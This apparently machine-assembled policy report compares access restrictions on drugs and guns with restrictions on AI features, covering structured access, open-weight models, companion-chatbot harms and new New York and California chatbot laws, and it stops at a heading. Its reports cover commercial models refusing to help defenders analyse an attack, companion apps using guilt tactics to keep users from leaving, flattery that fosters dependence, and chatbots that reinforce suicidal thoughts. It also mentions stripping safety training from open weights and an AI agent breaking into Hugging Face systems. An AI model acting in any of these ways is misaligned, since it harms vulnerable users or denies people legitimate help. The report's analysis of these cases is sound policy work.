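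When clozapine's registry failed, the FDA let pharmacists dispense the drug without it. When isotretinoin's registry, iPLEDGE, failed, dermatologists asked the FDA to suspend the requirement, but the agency instead pressed the manufacturers to repair the system. Keeping the requirement was defensible for patients who could become pregnant, but much less so for everyone else. Anyone who builds an access check should decide before launch what happens if it breaks, and the answer can depend on how dangerous the product is to each group of users.

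iPLEDGE probably does prevent birth defects. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled patients who can become pregnant now do so each year. In Canada, which relies on education and consent forms, a study of prescriptions from 1996 to 2011 estimated 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 female patients during treatment. The true difference is likely smaller, because iPLEDGE depends on people to report pregnancies and some patients may simply stop taking the drug and say nothing. More directly, the second test has caught at least 516 pregnancies before the patient started treatment.

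The registry also discourages treatment even when it works normally. *Administrative Burden of iPLEDGE* (2022) cites a 29% fall in isotretinoin prescriptions in the two years after iPLEDGE began. In a survey of 510 dermatologists cited by *Equity Evaluation*, about 30% had sometimes decided not to prescribe the drug for severe acne because of the paperwork. The burden falls mainly on women. *Prescribing Patterns of Oral Antibiotics and Isotretinoin for Acne* reports that in one Colorado hospital system, 10.4% of female acne patients received isotretinoin, compared with 21.5% of male patients. iPLEDGE can't explain the whole gap, since men were also more likely to get antibiotics, which need no registry. Women may also seek care for milder acne or use hormonal treatments instead.

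FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2026) announced looser rules in February, and they took effect in August. Patients can now take pregnancy tests at home during treatment. *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026), from NCPA, an association of American pharmacists, adds that a patient who misses the seven-day prescription window can repeat the test immediately. Previously, a patient who missed the window for a first prescription had to wait at least 19 days between tests. The manufacturers had called that wait essential, but it had detected only 12 pregnancies in about five years.

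### Licences, age gates and counters compared

Products that changed tier help explain why similar rules had different results elsewhere. Restrictions worked best when lawful sellers controlled most of the supply and blocked buyers had a safer alternative, and worked badly when an illegal market was ready to replace the lawful one. How strict a check was on paper mattered less than whether officials could enforce it without cutting off many people who qualified.

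| | Licensing | Age gates | Behind-the-counter sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effectiveness** | Handgun permits probably reduce gun deaths. Staged driving licences cut fatal crashes among the youngest drivers, but crashes rose at 18. | The US drinking age saves lives although most teenagers drink. Results for tobacco are mixed. | Pseudoephedrine limits closed laboratories but did not reduce methamphetamine use. Smaller paracetamol packs probably saved lives. |
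| **Equity** | Fees, travel and waiting weigh most on poorer applicants. Officials with discretion may refuse harmless people. | Adults who look young or lack identification bear most of the burden. | The cost to each customer is small, but millions pay it. People without identification may lose access. |
| **Evasion** | Stand-in buyers, private sales and theft | Older friends, careless shops and, online, VPNs or unregulated sites | Groups that split purchases, false identification and supplies from elsewhere |
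| **Did well when** | The rule also covered private sales, or users needed a valid licence each time | Harm came mainly from heavy use, and getting large amounts took effort | Harm was impulsive, or small producers depended on local shops |
| **Strength of evidence** | Fairly good that handgun permits help, poor on how much; good for the youngest drivers; very little for explosives precursors | Strong for alcohol, mixed for tobacco, weak for online checks | Strong that pseudoephedrine limits did not cut drug use; moderate for paracetamol |

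## How do AI features differ from goods on a shelf?

After selling tablets, a pharmacist cannot see who takes them or get them back, so the pharmacist must do any checking before the sale. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers keeps control while customers use it, and can enforce rules that no shop could. With an open-weight model, the developer has even less control than the pharmacist, because one download can become any number of copies.

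### Control after the sale

Customers reach a hosted model through an app or a website, so the company can switch a feature off for one person and leave it on for another, whereas a bottle of whisky works the same way for whoever opens it. Fortune's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting laws* (2025) reports that Character.AI, a companion platform, stopped under-18s from talking to its chatbots. Companies can also make narrower changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users react to changes in companion services, reports that Chai limited the chat history users could see to 14 days, Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to different models.

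A company can also watch how people use a feature. A shop assistant has a few seconds to judge a customer, while a chatbot company may have months of conversation to notice that someone is becoming dependent or planning an attack. It can then restrict people based on what they do, which is a better guide to risk than their age. The drawback is that staff or software must read private conversations.

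A company can withdraw an AI feature immediately. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites a news report that the companies behind three Chinese chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, took down their agent services shortly before new rules on emotional companionship took effect. Users can't stock up on a hosted chatbot, whereas Australians had more than a year to stock up on codeine before it became prescription-only.

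Such speed can hurt people in a way that shop rules do not. The codeine rule did not affect tablets people already had at home, but a company that switches off a companion chatbot takes away something the user already has. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on these chatbots, describes users who wanted limits on sexual material but thought abrupt, total restrictions harmed people who used the chatbots to cope.

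### Structured access

AI developers first tried to manage risk by delaying release. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in stages, and the largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A staged release makes everyone wait the same length of time, and then the developer permanently gives up control of the model.

The researcher Toby Shevlane proposed a lasting alternative in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer keeps the model, lets users interact with it only at arm's length, and limits what they can do with it. The developer also has to stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation while leaving safe ones available. Today's tiered-access schemes, including the verified-access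 programmes for cybersecurity work, grew out of this idea.

Structured access also concentrates power, because the developer decides who gets which capability and can see how they use it. Commey points out that restriction protects subscription revenue, so a company may restrict more than is good for society. It may also release capabilities too freely when the harm from misuse falls on other people. A regulator therefore can't assume that the tier a company chooses reflects the danger.

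### Copies and changing roles

Unlike a bottle of whisky, a copied AI model doesn't run out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The model's built-in safeguards can also be removed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200 of computing.

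Websites that distribute models still have some control over them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these sites can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Removing a model does not affect copies that people already have.

A second difference, which also affects hosted models, is that users can give a general chatbot a role its maker never offered, while a product such as whisky stays the same. Character.AI alone offers more than 10 million user-made characters, from therapists to trip planners, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). As Tech Policy Press observes, the one-third content threshold in many pornography laws cannot work for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no stock of content until somebody types a message.

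Legislators therefore have trouble defining what they are restricting. A rule for "companion apps" would not cover a homework helper that a lonely teenager treats as a girlfriend. A rule against memory would cover that helper, but also a tutor that tracks which fractions a pupil finds hard. The JCOTS *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features instead of content. This works well for memory, which engineers can switch off and inspectors can test for, but less well for companionship, which also depends on how the user talks to the chatbot.

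### Capability tiers and product recalls

Toh and Jain would restrict whole models according to how much damage they could do. Anyone could use and download models in the lowest tier, which are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could download them. An independent body would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record:

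tier = the highest tier that any of the four scores indicates

Under this rule, an agent that can act for long periods without supervision moves towards the top tier even if it is otherwise unremarkable.

The scheme suits dangers that grow with capability, such as hacking, but it is a poor fit for companion chatbots. A chatbot built on a modest model can still become somebody's closest confidant, yet it would score low on capability, autonomy and probably field. Toh and Jain's rule could therefore leave it open to anonymous users of any age.

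Restricting a whole model also blocks a great deal of harmless use. A mathematician who wants help with a proof would face the same vetting as someone looking for weaknesses in a bank's software. Restricting only the hacking feature would spare the mathematician, but the company would then have to recognise hacking requests, and a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. Whole-model rules are easier to enforce but restrict more harmless use, so they make sense only where the harm is very serious and no one can separate the dangerous feature from the rest.

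In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the legal scholar Bernstein (2026) starts from the product's effect on health. Bernstein argues that bills barring minors from companion chatbots resemble product recalls, which take an unsafe product off the market until its maker fixes it. Car makers already carry out some recalls by remote software update, and an AI company could disable a harmful feature in the same way. To bring a chatbot back, the company would have to show that the chatbot has safeguards against self-harm, does not foster emotional dependence and does not disrupt children's social development. Bernstein also wants new products to need approval before launch, as medicines do.

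This proposal's strength is that it makes the company produce the evidence. It also binds every competitor at once, which matters because a company that makes its chatbot less absorbing on its own will lose users to the others. But a car recall usually concerns a defect that engineers can find and repair, whereas the attachment a companion creates may be what customers want. Showing that a chatbot does not disrupt a child's social development could take years, so a recall on those terms may be hard to tell from a ban. Because this recall would apply only to minors, it would also need age checks, with their weaknesses. Bernstein answers that the rule should make companies exclude minors by default, even if some still get in.

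Foreign companies could ignore a national recall, so Bernstein proposes that app stores remove their products and payment companies refuse to serve them. App-store removal looks like a fairly weak barrier. When Apple's store no longer carried the companion app SpicyChat, its users had to move to the web version, and *Disrupted Companionship* reports that they complained about losing convenient access on their phones. Cutting off payments would probably do more against a service that depends on subscriptions, but little against a free one.

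### How much harm a restriction averts

The arithmetic of blocked purchases also applies to features. Let *b* be the share of at-risk users whom a restriction blocks, *s* the share of those blocked users who move elsewhere, and *r* the danger of the alternative relative to the original. Then

share of harm averted = *b*(1 − *s*·*r*)

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real service.

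| Case | *b* | *s* | *r* | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Stricter check | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5% |
| Fewer blocked users leave | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 42% |
| More dangerous alternative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −15% |
| More dangerous alternative and stricter check | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −22.5% |

At the starting point, the rule blocks 60% of at-risk users but averts only 15% of the harm. Blocking 90% of them raises the harm averted to 22.5%, while persuading more of the blocked users to avoid the alternative raises it to 42%. As with blocked purchases, the rule causes more harm than it prevents when *s*·*r* exceeds 1, and a check that blocks more at-risk users then increases the net harm.

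The best argument for restricting a single feature is that a teenager who can still use a chatbot for homework and ordinary conversation has less reason to look for another one than a teenager who has lost the whole product. Even so, Tech Policy Press warns that minors may leave a special under-18 version if they think it is inferior.

The formula probably makes restrictions look better than they are, because the users most attached to the feature are likely to search hardest for a replacement and may be harmed most by what they find. It also omits what blocked users lose, including the support some of them got from the feature.

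### What blocked users can find instead

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months from January to May. Both compare models that the public can use, and companies may have stronger ones in-house.

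The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a different measure in October, so we can't tell from the two results whether the gap has started to grow again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that an earlier Kimi model performed significantly below the newest hosted models.

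*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes a bleaker view, but it goes too far in arguing that open models have overtaken the debate about limiting Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. A few months can be enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, and AISI treats the gap before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders. But a restriction that provides only those months needs a plan for using them.

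In Commey's model, each group locked out of an AI feature finds a substitute at a steady rate *λ* per year, so the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). At the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting after a year. The restriction would therefore hold back defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Casual misusers rarely look for a substitute, so most would stay locked out, which may be reason enough to keep the restriction.

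Defenders have already needed a substitute for commercial models. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material looked like hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

Someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, more than a teenager would have at home. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the performance of the best models within a year. That delay matters for hacking but hardly for companionship, because last year's models could already hold an affectionate conversation.

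Most people who lose a companion chatbot will probably not install anything, since other websites offer one. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of romantic roleplay on Character.AI, suggests that users may turn to less regulated platforms if the company restricts output heavily. The study bases this on the demand for intimate roleplay and on Reddit complaints about too little sexual content, and does not measure how many users would switch. The best evidence of such movement still comes from age checks on pornography sites. Nobody has a good estimate of *s* for companion chatbots, or of *r*.

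Other users will borrow or buy access from an adult who has passed the check, much as some people get a gun through a friend with a clean record. Commey lists buying access through intermediaries as one route open to well-funded attackers. Reliable figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Sharing an account is easier than a straw purchase because the lender keeps their own access. But the company can detect an account that several people seem to be using and close it, which cuts off all of them. Memory may also discourage people from sharing an AI companion, since few want their secrets mixed up with somebody else's.

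### Questions to settle before restricting a feature

1. How grave is the harm? Europe licenses explosives precursors on thin evidence because a single failure could kill many people. A feature that wastes people's evenings needs much better evidence before anyone restricts it.
2. Who bears it? Mill's objection applies if the victims are competent adult users, but not if they are strangers or children.
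3. Can a regulator define the feature? An inspector can check whether a chatbot remembers last week's conversation. "Simulating a human relationship" is much harder to test, and a cautious company may respond by making its chatbot colder to everyone.
4. Can the company tell risky users from the rest? Age, professional credentials and behaviour each work for some features. Where none of them does, the restriction will fall mostly on people who would have come to no harm.
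5. What would blocked users turn to? A milder version from the same company keeps *s*·*r* low. If a worse service is one search away, the restriction may need to wait until regulators can do something about that service.

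## Does persistent AI companionship do enough harm to justify restricting it?

The evidence justifies restricting some features of AI companions, especially for children, but not banning AI companions for adults altogether. In experiments on adults, a warm chatbot relieves loneliness for a while and makes people more attached to it, but a month of use leaves their mental health about the same. The worst harms appear in individual cases, some involving children, and nobody knows how common they are.

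### How many people use chatbots for company

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a 2025 national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But Bernstein reports that only 33% of teenagers in that survey had used one for personal interaction, such as emotional support, friendship or romance. The 33% figure is the better guide to how many teenagers use AI for companionship. In another 2025 survey, only 64% of teenagers used chatbots at all, so the first survey must have counted "companions" very broadly.

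*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship.

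People can also start using a chatbot for other reasons and later come to treat it as a companion. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A rule based on what people want when they sign up would miss much of this use.

### Five features that could create dependence

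Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence on two of these features, professed affection and memory, because they varied them separately. Their 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal calculations, which gave finer control than written instructions. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had life experiences. Only some participants got a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

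Professed affection could create dependence because people respond to it much as they would to affection from a friend. In the trial, people who used warm versions were about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and about six points more interested in future AI companionship. Meanwhile, warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth.

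About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of growing dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The pattern is an early sign, not an addiction, but because participants were randomly assigned, the additional cases can be attributed to the chatbot's warmth. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

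Memory saves users from explaining themselves again, and it gives them a shared history to lose if they leave. But in the trial it had little effect on attachment. It moved people only three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool. Warm versions without memory seemed more personalised than cold ones. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter, but for now the case for restricting memory alone is weak.

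Unprompted messages from an AI companion can bring back a user who would otherwise have spent the evening doing something else. *Model State Law*, a draft bill from the American campaign group Public Citizen, calls this "companionship nudging" and would ban it for minors. None of the main trials tests these messages separately, so the case against them depends on how plausible the mechanism is.

Flattery makes a chatbot easier company than a person who sometimes disagrees. Bernstein cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues finding that flattering AI promotes dependence and makes people less inclined to act for the good of others. Companies may encourage flattery unintentionally, because they often train models on users' preference ratings from single conversations. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month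 later.

A chatbot can also discourage the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used software posing as users to say goodbye to six popular companion apps 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. Because the users were simulated, this figure doesn't measure how often real people encounter such tactics. In logs of real conversations, however, people were more likely to say goodbye explicitly after a long conversation, so the most engaged users give the apps more chances to try these tactics.

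In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The experiments measured extra use, not dependence. Still, this is the easiest feature to restrict, because users gain almost nothing from it. Companies might not gain much either, since the replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app.

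### Short relief from loneliness

Professed affection is harder to restrict, because it also produces much of the benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points out of 100 with a caring companion, by 2.1 with a neutral assistant, and not at all with a chatbot that could only help with sums, unit conversions and grammar. The companion did better mainly because it made people feel heard.

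The same paper describes a week-long trial in which 314 people talked to a companion every day. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards. A comparison group of 362 people, who only answered a daily questionnaire, also grew less lonely over the week. The results therefore support attributing the relief after each session to the chatbot, but not the decline over the week.

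Other people may do more good than chatbots, if they are available. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Participants had first met their peers briefly in person, which may have helped. The review also cites a six-week study of college students in which those given a companion app designed for wellbeing ended up better off than those who were not.

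Longer trials of general chatbots have found no such benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who used a warm version for four weeks did not differ in emotional or social health from those who used a cold one. The margin of error rules out an average effect on emotional health larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics.

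### Do heavy users become lonely, or lonely people heavy users?

The trial most often cited as evidence of harm cannot answer this question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. But no group was assigned to go without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

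The trial attracted attention for finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the trial's preregistered research questions, which concern voice and topic rather than length of use.

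The randomized comparisons give little evidence that more human-like chatbots do more harm. With time spent held constant, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. The voice results are harder to interpret because voice also led people to talk for longer, so holding time constant removes part of its effect.

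Two studies from 2026 suggest that chatbots could make people lonelier by taking the place of human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would usually have put to ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

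This study is good evidence that AI use can cause some loneliness, but weak evidence that AI companions do, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. If someone asks an AI for help with a spreadsheet instead of talking to a colleague, restricting companionship features will not restore that conversation. The study also included only people who accepted $40 a week to stop using AI, and anyone deeply attached to a chatbot would probably have refused.

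Zhang and colleagues studied companionship more directly, but without an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing, which was mostly explained by their spending less time with other people. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, chatbots may have crowded out friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to chatbots. Engagement at the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. The study also lost 63% of its participants, so it is best read as a reason to run a trial.

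### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Average effects can obscure rare but severe harms. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after a long romantic exchange with a Character.AI chatbot, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). His family sued the company in late 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, later asked a Senate subcommittee for age verification that would keep under-18s away from chatbots. Adam Raine died at 16 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT during a period of acute distress. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025.

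More lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A complaint gives one side's account, and even a verdict would decide whether a company was responsible for a particular death, not how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

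Single cases can show how a chatbot might do serious harm. Fraser and colleagues find several recurring features: intense emotional exchanges, replies that reinforce harmful or delusional beliefs, and nothing that interrupts the conversation or sends the user to another person for help. They treat the deaths as warnings and say that the deaths do not show that chatbots cause such harm in general.

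A rate is much harder to work out. Transformer reports an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that, each week, roughly 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show clear signs in their chats of planning or intending suicide. With about 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Among so many people in distress, some would die soon after talking to a chatbot even if it had no influence on them. But coroners rarely record whether someone had been using AI, so investigators may be missing deaths to which it contributed.

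Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika, a companion app, had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports are as hard to interpret as the deaths, because nobody knows what would have happened to these people without the app. Both kinds of evidence support making chatbots respond well in a crisis, but they can't show whether banning companions would save lives overall.

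### Users with few alternatives

A ban would hurt some people more than others. Fraser and colleagues report that companions often supplement human relationships, and that people turn to them during stress or loss, or when they have little other support. A widower, for example, may have nobody else to talk to in the middle of the night.

Yet isolation also seems to raise the risk. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research in which companions helped isolated people feel heard, but heavy, dependent use could make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. A company therefore can't use loneliness alone to predict whether a companion will help or harm someone.

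Withdrawing a companion can also hurt people. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues' paper on farewells. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access after only a month of use. These reactions show that people were attached, but not that the attachment was good for them, since people who give up cigarettes miss them too.

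The distress is mainly a reason to introduce a restriction carefully. Public Citizen supports keeping minors away from simulated relationships, but it warns, without giving figures, that sudden changes to chatbots have triggered mental health crises. It recommends closing the features to new users immediately and phasing them out slowly for existing ones. This seems sensible, though it leaves the most attached children exposed for longer. *Disrupted Companionship* likewise predicts that the effects will depend on the kind of change and how a company makes it.

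### Age, illness, heavy use or crisis?

New laws and Character.AI's own policy set limits by age. The best argument for this comes from child development. Bernstein explains that the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop quickly in adolescence, while those that control impulses don't mature until the mid-twenties. Teenagers also learn from arguments and embarrassment with their peers, which they can avoid by talking to a chatbot that always agrees with them. Since protecting a child needs less justification than overruling an adult, this may be enough to support limits on warmth and flattery for minors, even without trials.

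Research on adults doesn't support an age limit. Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent, and Zhang and colleagues found in a survey that older users engaged slightly more a year later. We can't infer much about 14-year-olds from either result. But an age limit would clearly miss some people at risk. Fraser and colleagues list the case of a Belgian father who died after a companion chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

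Other personal traits may predict risk better. In exploratory findings from Fang and colleagues' trial, people who tended to form strong attachments were more likely to become lonely, and those who had already used companion chatbots were more likely to become dependent. To act on these findings, a company would have to give users a psychological questionnaire or infer their personalities from their messages, and it could use the same profile to sell them a subscription. Screening for mental illness raises a similar problem, because a company seldom knows a user's diagnosis, and demanding one would put ill people off and create a store of medical records.

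Companies already record how long people spend on their services, so they can act on heavy use without reading messages, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides no evidence about people who talk to a companion for five hours a day. Zhao and colleagues found that daily use did not predict how much people benefited from a break, although people with older accounts benefited more. This evidence could justify reminding users to take a break, but not locking them out.

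A crisis is the most useful sign because it indicates danger now, but software can detect one only by examining what people write. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in conversations. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a million users would include 1,500 in crisis. The classifier would flag 1,425 of them and 9,985 other users, so only about one in eight flagged users would be in crisis.

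With those odds, the response must do little harm to the other seven. A chatbot can stop the roleplay, ask directly whether the user is safe and offer a crisis line, all within the conversation and without storing a label or alerting staff. Locking the account or calling the police would punish many people for a sad joke or a line from a novel, and could teach those in real danger to hide it.

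## How do the new chatbot laws restrict companion features by age?

New York and California both restrict companion features by age, but they treat people of unknown age differently. New York requires companies to withhold the features until they have checked that a user is an adult. California lets companies rely largely on an age signal from the user's phone, and lets parents switch some features back on for their children. Neither law takes effect before 1 January 2027, so only their design can be judged so far.

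### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It applies to any "covered AI companion". The text of the law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines this as a generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition describes almost every chatbot. The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The table compares them with the closest rules for children in California's SB 1119, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service.

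| What New York's law counts as unsafe | Closest California rule for children |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | No claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | No simulated romantic interest or claims of a special understanding |
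| Presenting output as its own opinion, or making emotional appeals | No asking for money to keep the relationship going |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote | No encouraging reliance on it for emotional support |
| Using health or personal matters learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session | Memory across conversations off by default |
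| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Regular reminders that it is AI |
| Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general names it in regulations | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, drinking or drug use |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, or helping to hide use |
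| Putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

California mostly requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against the listed behaviours, so a single bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law. New York makes it unlawful to provide the feature at all.

New York's memory rule requires a chatbot to stop using covered information when the session ends or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. If a user mentions a divorce and starts a new session an hour later, the chatbot may not bring up the divorce. According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the memory rule bars only the use of that information.

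The rule also has no exception for safety. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he is thinking about suicide, the chatbot may not use that information on Tuesday, even to answer him more carefully. California avoids this problem by leaving information needed for a child's safety out of its definition of memory. New York could fix it with a short amendment. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that the governor can use chapter amendments, which lawmakers pass to revise a bill they have already approved.

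### Restricted until checked

Section 1801 forbids a company to provide any of the twelve features to a user in New York unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor". A covered minor is someone the company actually knows to be under 18.

Requiring a check for every user stops a company from protecting itself by never asking anyone's age. A 45-year-old whom the company has not checked gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. Under the knowledge standard, a company does not break the law if a 17-year-old fools a proper check and gets every feature, because it did not know the user was a minor. The two rules address different problems, so they are more compatible than the Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* claimed. The memo, from a New York employers' group, argued that they contradict each other. But the group was right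 that the law effectively requires checks on adults too, and adults who look young or lack documents will find them hardest to pass.

Under this law, an adult who passes the check can use all twelve features, including those that encourage self-harm. A separate state law, in force since November 2025, protects adults by requiring notices and safeguards in AI companions.

Companies must check users' ages with methods that the attorney general permits under the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. Where the attorney general's rules are not in force, S9051B requires companies to offer more than one method, at least one of which must work without government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another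 law requires them to keep it.

These substitute rules may soon matter because the trade group NetChoice has sued to block the SAFE for Kids Act on free-speech grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). If NetChoice wins, companies might lose the act's list of methods for checking ages but would probably still have to check them under the chatbot law.

The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots for customer service, and those for research, technical help or saving labor, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up does not qualify, and neither does a general chatbot. The law has no separate exemption for education.

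The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to give up profits or destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The text does not define what counts as one violation. A company that gave an unsafe feature to 1,000 teenagers would face up to $25 million if each affected user counts as a violation, and far more if each message does. California sets its penalties per affected child, so one violation affecting 1,000 teenagers would cost at most $5 million if the company was negligent and $15 million if it acted intentionally.

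### What California replaced

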